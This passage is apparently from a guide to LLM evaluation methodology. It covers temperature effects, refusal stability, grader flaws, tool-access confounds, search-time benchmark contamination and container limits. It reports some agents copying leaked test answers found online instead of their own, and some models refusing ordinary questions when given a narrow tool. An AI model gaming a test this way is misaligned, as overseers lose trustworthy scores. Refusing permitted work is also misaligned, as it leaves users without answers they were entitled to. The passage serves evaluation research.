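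On nearly all the questions, the success rate changed with temperature in one of two ways. Without outside sources of randomness, a model at temperature 0 gives the same answer every time, so it either always solves a question or never does. If it always solves the question, raising the temperature can only introduce mistakes, and the success rate falls from 100% towards zero. If it never does, the success rate first rises, because the model sometimes departs from its usual wrong approach, and then falls as the text becomes less coherent.

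A hypothetical test with one question of each kind shows how a higher temperature can lower pass@1 and raise pass@10:

| | Temperature 0 | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Question A, one attempt | 100% | 80% |
| Question B, one attempt | 0% | 10% |
| pass@1 for the test | 50% | 45% |
| pass@10 for the test | 50% | 83% |

At the higher temperature, the model loses 20 points on A and gains only 10 on B, so pass@1 falls. With ten attempts, the loss on A disappears, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.2^10, or almost zero. On B, the chance of failing all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the model solves it at least once 65% of the time. Pass@10 is the average of 100% and 65%, or about 83%.

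Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had almost the same average accuracy at every temperature up to 1.2 on five sets of questions. But on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts varied noticeably with temperature, because some hard problems were solvable at one temperature and apparently not at another.

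They concluded that evaluators who want to find everything a model can solve should spread the attempts over many temperatures. Across four Qwen3 models, doing so solved 7.3 percentage points more questions than 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6, but it used about twelve times as many attempts. In a fairer comparison on the 30 mathematics problems, increasing the attempts at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems, while spreading the attempts over many temperatures solved two more. The difference in one of their examples could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9, but if its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail all 1,024 attempts about 13% of the time.

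Orly and colleagues later found that the best possible mix of temperatures beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they took the simpler approach of choosing a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. An evaluator who plans to report pass@50 should therefore tune the temperature for pass@50 instead of reusing the value that gave the best pass@1.

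### Long answers and unlikely tokens

Higher temperatures can do more damage in long answers, because every token is another chance for the model to pick one that ruins the answer. Suppose that each step has one such token, and that it scores 10 points below the best token. At temperature T, it is exp(−10/T) times as likely as the best token, which is about 1/22,000 as likely at T = 1. The table shows the chance of finishing without drawing it.

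| Temperature | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.97% | 99% |
| 1 | 98% | 64% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 9% |

A sweep on short questions could therefore show almost no effect between 0.7 and 1, even though the same model fails a third of its long tasks at 1. In this example, a top-p of 0.95 would remove the token that causes the failures at all three temperatures, which is another reason to keep the cut-offs fixed.

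This calculation overstates the risk to real trajectories, because many odd tokens do no harm and an agent that runs a wrong command can read the error message and try again. DeepSWE-preview even solved far more tasks at temperature 1 than at 0, although its trajectories were long. The calculation is a reason not to extend a result from short answers to long ones, but evaluators can't use it to predict how much performance a given agent will lose.

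### Loops under greedy decoding

Temperature 0 carries a different risk for reasoning models, which sometimes repeat the same text until they reach their length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open-weight reasoning models 60 problems from a high-school mathematics contest, with 20 attempts per problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 items appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

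Smaller models looped more. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Models also looped more on harder problems. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

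Pipis and colleagues explain one cause with a simplified model of training. In the training data, the writer makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. There are five ways to make progress, and which one is right depends on the problem. A model that can't tell which one is right learns to give each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable single option, so greedy decoding chooses it. If the situation afterwards looks the same, greedy decoding chooses it again. Repetition also raises the probability that the model assigns to further repetition.

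In this example, sampling at temperature 1 breaks the loop because the model tries to make progress 70% of the time. But it still picks the right step only 14% of the time, so it may need many tries. This fits the researchers' results with real models. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker models mostly stopped looping but still wrote longer responses than the larger model that had produced their training data. The researchers therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

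Looping can distort a comparison between temperatures, because a response that never reaches an answer counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the problem. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models with weights compressed to two bits each. The compressed Qwen3-32B scored 60.6% under greedy decoding, where it looped in 28.8% of its responses, and 65.0% at temperature 0.6, where it looped less often. The compressed Qwen3-8B scored 16–17% at both temperatures and looped or reached the output limit in almost every response. Evaluators should report how many responses looped or reached the output limit at each temperature, so that readers can distinguish these failures from wrong answers.

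### Effects and null results

In 2024, Renze and Guven studied how temperature affects problem solving. According to Wu and colleagues, the study found nearly flat accuracy curves and concluded that temperature doesn't affect reasoning performance within a certain range. Several recent studies agree about average accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* found near-zero changes, and *GYROval* found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the developers' recommended settings for any of eleven models on questions about cultural values. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 75.47% at temperature 0 and 75.60% at a higher temperature. Its looping responses fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000, though that drop could be due to chance.

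*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.6 and concluded that temperature doesn't fundamentally change a model's reasoning ability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% with greedy decoding and 60.0% with sampling, but on only 60 instances per configuration. At that sample size, each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the study can't rule out that sampling lowers accuracy by 10 points or more.

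Other studies found apparently real effects in both directions. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the success rate of ministral-3 fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1. Two Gemma 4 models barely changed, and gpt-oss-20b improved with temperature when it used more reasoning. QwQ-32B's flat score is a counterexample to the idea that reasoning models improve with temperature, which the paper treats as common knowledge.

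Higher temperatures helped most clearly in groups of GPT-4.1 agents that had to solve a task together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) ran 7,150 experiments with 3 to 15 agents and temperatures from 0 to 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 60%. Each extra agent reduced the odds by 8%, so raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had about the same effect as removing five agents.

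Whether a higher temperature raises or lowers scores can also depend on what the evaluator measures. In *HeuriGym* (2025), agents wrote programs to solve optimisation problems. Higher temperatures led to better solutions, but more of the programs failed to produce a valid one. The agents would therefore score higher at temperature 1 if graded on solution quality, but higher at temperature 0 if graded on the number of problems solved. *OPT-BENCH* (2025) found that the best temperature for its optimisation agents varied between models, and that raising it to 0.8 generally made proprietary models perform worse.

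An average can hide large changes on particular kinds of task. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) tested three models on working out a hidden rule by experimenting, and concludes that temperature had only a slight effect. Averaged over twelve groups of tasks, the differences were 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and −1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. But DeepSeek-V3's difference was 27 points in one group and −13.5 in another. An evaluator would need repeated attempts within each group to find out whether such gaps are due to chance.

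Most of these studies changed the temperature for only a few models, often open-weight ones. They give no general rule for choosing a temperature, and an evaluator who needs to know the effect on a particular model and task has to measure it.

### Refusals that change between attempts

In a safety test, the evaluator also wants to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request once will do so again. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Top-p and top-k sampling were turned off. A grader model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer with warnings, or compliance.

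Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of responses that have the most common label:

SSI = largest label count / number of responses

If a model refuses a request 10 times, answers it partially 7 times and complies 3 times, the index is 10/20, or 0.5. An index of 1 means all the responses got the same label. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of requests that got at least two different labels. The table shows the flip rate over the five seeds at each temperature.

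| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Flip rates rose from 5–12% at temperature 0 to 12–24% at temperature 1. The average index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, because most requests got the same label every time.

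Flip rates are hard to compare across studies because they grow with the number of attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of giving an unusual response to a request, that request will flip in about 23% of tests with five attempts and 64% of tests with 20. Larsen's range of 18–28% is based on all 20 responses, so it shouldn't be compared with a five-attempt figure from another study. Flip rates also depend on the number of labels. Averaged over the four models, the 20-response flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

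The flip rate also depends heavily on which requests are tested. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test with fewer copyright requests would probably have produced a much lower flip rate.

The grader caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. The model gave exactly the same text for all five seeds on 154 requests, but the grader gave mixed labels on 9 of them. If the grader were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would cause about 51 flips by itself, although identical responses may not be typical. With Llama 3.1, it gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 requests with identical responses. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency. Howard and colleagues avoided mixed labels on identical responses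 by grading each distinct response only once.

### What a refusal rate from one attempt can show

Larsen also checked how often one attempt by Llama 3.1 gave the same label as the majority of five, this time with a larger Llama model as the grader. The two labels matched on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the single attempt was one of the five. With three attempts at temperature 1, agreement rose to 94.8%.

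Larsen concludes that safety tests with one attempt per request are unreliable. This is true for judging a particular request, but much less so for estimating the average refusal rate, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 flipped between refusing and not refusing on 23.6% of requests. Suppose its choice was a coin flip on all of these requests and fixed on the rest. The variance of a single attempt would then be 0.25 on the requests that flipped, or 0.059 averaged over all 876 requests. The refusal rate from one run would have a standard deviation of √(0.059/876), or about 0.8 percentage points. One attempt per request is therefore enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 80% from one of 90% on these requests, but not from one of 81%.

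The average refusal rate doesn't show how many requests the model will sometimes answer. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten more responses to each. At temperature 1, Qwen2.5-7B refused again in 94–97% of its responses, depending on the test set, but 17% of the prompts got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. Not all of these responses were harmful, because some of the prompts were harmless and the model had refused them unnecessarily. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model refuses consistently has to sample several responses to each prompt and also report the share of prompts that the model answered at least once.

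Starting from greedy refusals also exaggerates the effect of temperature, because the refusal rate on those prompts starts at 100% and can only fall. The calculation leaves out prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding but refuses when it samples. On the harmful prompts in one test set, Gemma-4-12B refused 95% of the time both under greedy decoding and at temperature 2, even though about 2% of its greedy refusals in that set were no longer refusals when it sampled. The overall rate fell for other models. Qwen3.8-27B refused 88% of the harmful prompts in another set under greedy decoding and 79% at temperature 2, although some of its responses at that temperature were garbled.

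### Graders that look for fixed phrases

Some graders detect refusals by looking for a standard opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". This works well under greedy decoding, because models tend to refuse in the same words. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one test set with a standard opening or something close to it, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the sampled responses to those prompts differed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens.

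Howard and colleagues examined how temperature changes the form of refusals. They took the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and collected 10,190 sampled responses at each temperature. Three grader models voted on whether each response was a refusal, and a separate program checked for conventional openings. The table merges their three categories of refusals that use other wording.

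| Response | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a conventional opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent response that is not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The share of refusals that began with a conventional opening fell from 75.8% at temperature 1 to 51.1% at temperature 2. The model more often began by writing that it was there to give legal advice or that it would advise against the idea.

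A grader that looks only for the conventional openings would report that the refusal rate fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, a loss of 25 points. According to the three grader models, it fell from 95.6% to 92.5%, a loss of 3 points. The phrase-matching grader's figure is the product of two numbers:

measured refusal rate = actual refusal rate × share of refusals that the grader recognises

At temperature 1, the measured refusal rate is 95.6% × 75.8% = 72.5%. If the model had kept refusing at the same rate and only its wording had changed, the measured rate at temperature 2 would be 95.6% × 51.1% = 48.9%. Changed wording therefore explains almost 24 points of the 25-point drop. Even at temperature 1, the grader would miss about a quarter of the refusals.

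A phrase-matching grader counts garbled text as a failure to refuse, which makes the model look less safe, while a grader that counts only compliance may make the same model look safer. In Larsen's study, compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests this may reflect less coherent responses rather than better behaviour. Howard and colleagues found that grader models label garbled text unreliably, so they used a separate detector for it.

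Grader models make mistakes with ordinary text as well. In a check of 50 responses, the three-model vote agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 45. In all five disagreements, the models labeled the response a refusal and most of the annotators didn't. If such mistakes are more common with unconventional wording, the actual loss at temperature 2 was larger than 3 points. The check doesn't show whether these mistakes are more common there, because its results aren't broken down by temperature.

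An evaluator who varies the temperature should therefore check the grader against human labels at each temperature. About 100 human-labelled refusals at temperature 1 and 100 at temperature 2 would be enough to show that the phrase-matching grader recognised far fewer refusals at the higher temperature. The evaluator can then regrade the saved responses with a better grader, without running the model again.

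## Varying tool access in capability tests

An evaluator can change a model's temperature and leave the rest of the test alone, but adding a tool changes several things at once. Suppose a model answers 50% of a set of history questions correctly without web search and 60% with it. The search results may have supplied facts that the model lacked. But the model with search also received a different prompt, wrote more text and had several chances to reconsider its answer. It may also have found a web page with the answers to the test.

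### Changing only the tool

The table lists what usually changes along with a tool, and a control for each.

| What changes | How it can affect the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The tool's description may change the answers even if the model never calls the tool | Add a condition where the model sees the description but can't use the tool |
| Context length | Tool results fill the context, so the scaffold may cut or summarise earlier text | Set the same context limit and record every cut |
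| Number of steps | Each tool result gives the model another chance to notice a mistake | Allow the same number of rounds, and ask the model without the tool to check its work between them |
| Token budget | The model may write more reasoning when it has the tool | Set the same total limit and compare the tokens actually used |
| Tool errors | Crashes and timeouts cause failures only in the condition with the tool | Log them and rerun those attempts under a rule fixed in advance |
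| Access to the answer | Web pages or project files may contain the solution | Block known sources, search a fixed set of documents and check the trajectories |

Evaluators need a third condition, in which the prompt describes a tool that is inactive, to separate the effect of the description from the effect of using the tool. Suppose a model scores 60% with no tool, 54% with an inactive search tool and 70% with a working one. The description lowers the score by 6 points and working search raises it by 16, for a net gain of 10. A customer deciding whether to turn search on needs the net figure, while a researcher studying how much the search results help needs the 16-point figure.

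An evaluator can make a tool inactive in two ways, and each has a drawback. The first is to forbid calls through the provider's interface, but the evaluator should check that the tool's description still reaches the model. The second is to have the tool answer every call with a message that it is unavailable, but the model may then waste several rounds on repeated calls, or decline to answer because the search failed.

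The other instructions also have to match across conditions. If only the prompt for the search condition tells the model to verify every claim, the evaluator can't tell whether a gain came from the search tool or from the instruction to verify.

A model may use very different numbers of tokens with and without a tool, even under the same token limit. With a limit of 1 million tokens in both conditions, a model might stop after 5,000 tokens without search and use 80,000 with it. Some of the gain in score could then come from longer reasoning. The evaluator can check this by running both conditions at several levels of reasoning effort and comparing scores at similar token use. It also matters whether tool results count towards the limit, since a few long web pages could use up tokens that would be available for reasoning in the other condition.

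### A tool that the model doesn't need

The effect of merely having a tool available can be much larger than 6 points. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 500 pairs of questions from ten domains, each with a single tool. Only one question in each pair needed the tool. In geography, for example, the tool looked up data about places, which was necessary for finding the current population of Nagpur but not for naming the capital of Australia.

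Six models answered the second kind of question in three conditions. In the first, they had no tool. In the second, they had the domain's tool. In the third, they had the tool and the conversation already contained a call to it, made to answer the other question in the pair. The wording of the questions and the decoding settings stayed the same, and the prompt contained no instruction to use or avoid the tool. As a check, the models also answered the questions that needed the tool.

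Without a tool, the models answered 2,945 of 3,000 questions correctly, or 98.2%. With the unnecessary tool available, they answered 63.5% correctly. The last column of the table gives the results with an added instruction about how to treat tools.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unnecessary tool | Called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
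| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

The overall average of 63.5% doesn't describe any of the models well. GPT-OSS and Grok hardly changed, while the other four fell from an average of 98.4% to 46.6%. A different selection of models could have produced almost any average between those of the two groups.

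Unnecessary calls can't explain most of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's loss. It gave 380 fewer correct answers with a weather tool available than without one, but called the tool only 39 times. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, for example, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called its tool on 76% of the questions, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its errors. Grok made unnecessary calls on 16% of the questions and still answered every question correctly.

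Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they are allowed to answer. The added instruction said that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge, and it told the model to answer from that knowledge if the tool didn't fit the question. With this instruction, correct answers rose by 28 to 46 points in the four affected models. This fits the researchers' explanation, but an instruction to answer instead of refusing might have helped whatever caused the refusals.

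The instruction also affected questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool on 72.4% of these, down from 94.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Llama's correct answers rose from 35.0% to 87.2%. These correctness figures are less reliable than the figures in the table because the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question and the response but apparently no reference answer. It could check an answer about the capital of Australia from memory, but not one about the current weather in Paris.

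The researchers also suggest that tool access lowers accuracy most when the question is close to what the tool does. In their example, a tool for definite integrals made several models fail on indefinite ones. The unit converter is a counterexample. A question like "How many metres are in one kilometre?" is almost a conversion, but the median model answered 91% of the questions in that domain correctly, the best result of the ten domains.

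Each model answered each question only once per condition, which hardly matters for a loss of 380 answers out of 500 but does matter for smaller changes. Paturi and colleagues report that an earlier tool call helped the two most affected models and made things worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Among the questions it had answered correctly without a tool, Flash recovered 64 answers and newly lost 81 after the earlier call. By McNemar's test, a gap of 17 could easily be chance. Pro's gap was smaller, with 74 recovered and 86 lost. The recoveries are clear for Llama (165 recovered, 31 lost) and Flash-Lite (99 recovered, 21 lost).

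The experiment had no condition with an unrelated tool, such as the weather tool during geography questions, so it doesn't show whether any tool would have had this effect or only one on the same topic. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But a model that loses answers in this way will score too low on any test that offers it tools it doesn't need. An evaluator can check for this by asking some easy questions that require no tool, both with and without tools available.

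### Gains from useful tools

Tools that suit the task can raise scores a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without tools for several tests:

| Test | Tools | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Web search, page fetching, code execution | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| ArxivMath | Not specified | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Chartography | Container with the image file, image cropping | 29.6% | 83.0% |

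Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are difficult even for specialists. Anthropic ran it with and without tools, limiting both conditions to 1 million tokens per question, using the same grader model and turning off compaction. The score was 8.4 points higher with tools, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the individual tools. Adding a condition with code execution but no web access would show how much of the gain came from web access.

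The models' ranking changed with tool access. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.2 points higher than Opus 5 without tools and 0.8 points lower with them. Gaps this small may be due to chance, but they show how a developer could claim the lead for either model by choosing whether to report results with or without tools.

ArxivMath takes its problems from recent mathematics papers. Opus 5 attempted 49 problems four times each, for 196 attempts, so scores of 90.8% and 91.3% differ by one attempt. The tools made no measurable difference, though with scores already above 90%, they had little room to improve the result.

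Chartography tests whether a model can read specialised charts, such as wind roses and candlestick charts. The tools let the model enlarge part of the image and analyse it with code. Longer reasoning probably does not explain the 53-point gain, because Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored much higher with tools at the same or lower cost. Tools also narrowed Claude Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 from 6.4 points to 2.2.

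A tool can also change where a model puts its answer. In a test of long research reports, Anthropic's models used to mark the final report with tags, but at high reasoning effort they sometimes left the tags out, and the grader scored complete reports as empty. Anthropic now asks for the report in a file and grades only that file. A comparison of tool conditions is fair only if the grader can find the answer equally well in each.

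### Removing a tool without removing the ability

A low score without a tool may suggest that the model depends on it, but a high score may mean either that the model doesn't need the tool's function or that it has another way to perform it.

BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. According to The Decoder, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested eleven models without search or browsing tools. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions from memory, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62% of a Chinese version. So if a model scores 45% without search and 70% with it, the 70% is a poor measure of how well it searches. The problem grows over time, because information that one generation of models had to look up may be in the next generation's training data. *LiveBrowseComp* counters this by asking about recent events and regularly replacing its questions.

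An agent that loses one tool may keep the same ability through another. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), some agents searched a collection of documents through a conventional search index, and others explored the same files with terminal commands and no index. An evaluator who takes away the search tool but leaves a shell and the files has only made searching less convenient. Similarly, an agent without a browsing tool can still download web pages if its code runner has internet access.

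To remove an ability, the evaluator has to list and close every route to it. One way to check is to place a random code word in a document that only a search could reach. If the agent can still report the code word after the evaluator has removed the search tool, the agent has another way to search.

In coding tests based on public projects, an agent can sometimes find the solution in the project's version history, which may contain the later change that fixed the bug. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, built a stricter scaffold for two such tests, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It deletes the history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks the network, except for approved sites from which the agent can install software packages. These restrictions also take away resources that programmers use for legitimate reasons. Cursor prefers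 tests built from private projects, such as its own CursorBench, because agents can then use their normal tools without finding the solution.

### When web search finds the test's answers

Researchers often publish their tests online so that others can use them, and an agent with web search may find the questions together with the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They tested three search agents from Perplexity on three question sets (Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA) and flagged a question whenever the agent's sources included a copy of the test on HuggingFace, a site that hosts datasets.

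The abstract reports that about 3% of questions were flagged, but the share was about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of Humanity's Last Exam and submitted the copied answer. The test's makers had restricted access to the original dataset, but other users had uploaded open copies, some with the marker text that helps developers keep the questions out of training data removed.

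On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents were more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest. The copies may have helped, or the flagged questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran those questions with HuggingFace blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the copies raised the total score by only about half a point (0.034 × 15), which could still change the order of two closely ranked models.

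The researchers then restricted the agents' sources in several ways. To test the agents without search, they emptied the list of permitted sites, which left the search tool inactive. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high with search as without. Blocking HuggingFace removed only a small part of that gain, so most of it came from other sites. Limiting the search to pages from before the test's release also lowered the scores. Some of the excluded pages may have contained leaked answers, but others would have been ordinary sources. The date filter could also let through pages with no recorded date.

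Contamination depends on the search tool as well as the model. When Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, they almost never saw a HuggingFace page among the sources. They suspected that the agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

A check for one site also misses forums and exam-preparation pages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, on six sets of medical questions with search on and off. They had a language model check whether any page the agent read contained both the question and its answer. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

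| Test | Search off | Search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.47% | 87.34% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 91.96% | 94.86% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.45% | 40.61% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.44% | 24.83% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.0% |

Leaks were most common on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Search added 15 points there, and the agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly. The leaks added about 5 points if the agent would otherwise have matched its accuracy without search on those questions, or about 2 if it would have matched its accuracy with search on the other questions. Both estimates assume that the leaked questions were of average difficulty.

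On MedXpertQA, by contrast, leaks can explain very little of the 12-point gain from search, since fewer than 1% of the questions had a leaked answer.

According to the abstract, contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.83% overall but 20.78% on questions for which its search results included no suspicious web address. The second score covers only some of the questions, and those may have been harder. The detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions. Even if the agent would have failed all three without the leaks, they added only about 2 points.

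Frequent leaks don't always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could barely raise its score.

Wang and colleagues also show why suspicious web addresses are a weak sign of leaked answers. On two of the six tests, the agent did worse on questions where such addresses appeared in the search results than on the rest. A page about a dataset may not contain the answers, and an agent that starts looking for the dataset may be struggling with the question. Their own detector did better, finding 83% of the leaks on Medbullets, where humans checked the results.

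Developers can combine several filters. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the test, both in the search tool and in the tool that fetches pages. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as incorrect.

Marking every confirmed case wrong slightly overcorrects. Opus 5 solves 56% of the questions without any tools, so it would probably have answered many of the confirmed cases correctly anyway. Rerunning those questions with the source blocked would be more accurate. If confirmed cases made up 1% of all questions, marking them all wrong would give a score at least half a point lower than the rerun would.

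Filters also improve after a score is published. Anthropic (2026) lowered the earlier Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% in the changelog of its system card, because a better detector had found three more cases. Such corrections are another reason to archive complete transcripts.

### Searching a fixed set of documents

Evaluators can avoid much of this filtering by replacing the live web with documents they control. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for questions from BrowseComp. Its collection includes documents that support the answers and others that look relevant but don't help. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses the full benchmark of 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

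The fixed collection also lets the evaluator study the model and the search engine separately, by changing one while keeping the other the same. With a live search service, the evaluator can't see how the service ranks pages or when its index changes.

A collection assembled around the questions is probably easier to search than the web, because it leaves out most irrelevant pages. *CORE* therefore also used two much larger collections. The first is a copy of English Wikipedia from November 2023, which has about 6.1 million articles and was used for 232 questions. The second, ClimbMix, holds 553 million web documents that its makers collected independently of the test. A larger collection is more realistic, but the evaluator has to check that it contains the evidence for each answer and no copies of the test.

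Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't by itself prevent leaks. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. They found no leaks on 100 MedQA questions, but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A doctor who looks up the right article has done good research, but a test of medical reasoning shouldn't give credit for finding the article that the question came from.

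A fixed collection can't stop a model from answering from memory either, so the evaluator still needs a condition without search.

### Memory and processor limits

Two agents with the same code tools may be taking different tests if one runs on a more powerful machine. Evaluators usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with limits on memory and processor use. Anthropic noticed the effect of these limits when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work from the command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

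The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The official leaderboard used a system that let containers exceed the amount temporarily.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares results from a coding test run under six settings for resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

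Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while successes rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

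One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. This works under generous memory limits, but under tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions and need much less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use resources sparingly to models that make good use of large resources.

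Leaving crashed attempts out of the score is a mistake, because most of them would have failed anyway. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed, 34 fail and 6 crash. Dropping the crashes gives 60/94, or 64%. If the evaluator reruns the six with more memory and one succeeds, the score is 61%. This matters when comparing scores with and without tools, because a model that only writes text can't crash a container. Dropping the crashes would exaggerate the benefit of the code runner, and counting them all as failures would slightly understate it.

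The effect of extra memory depends on the test. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points. SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources than Terminal-Bench tasks.

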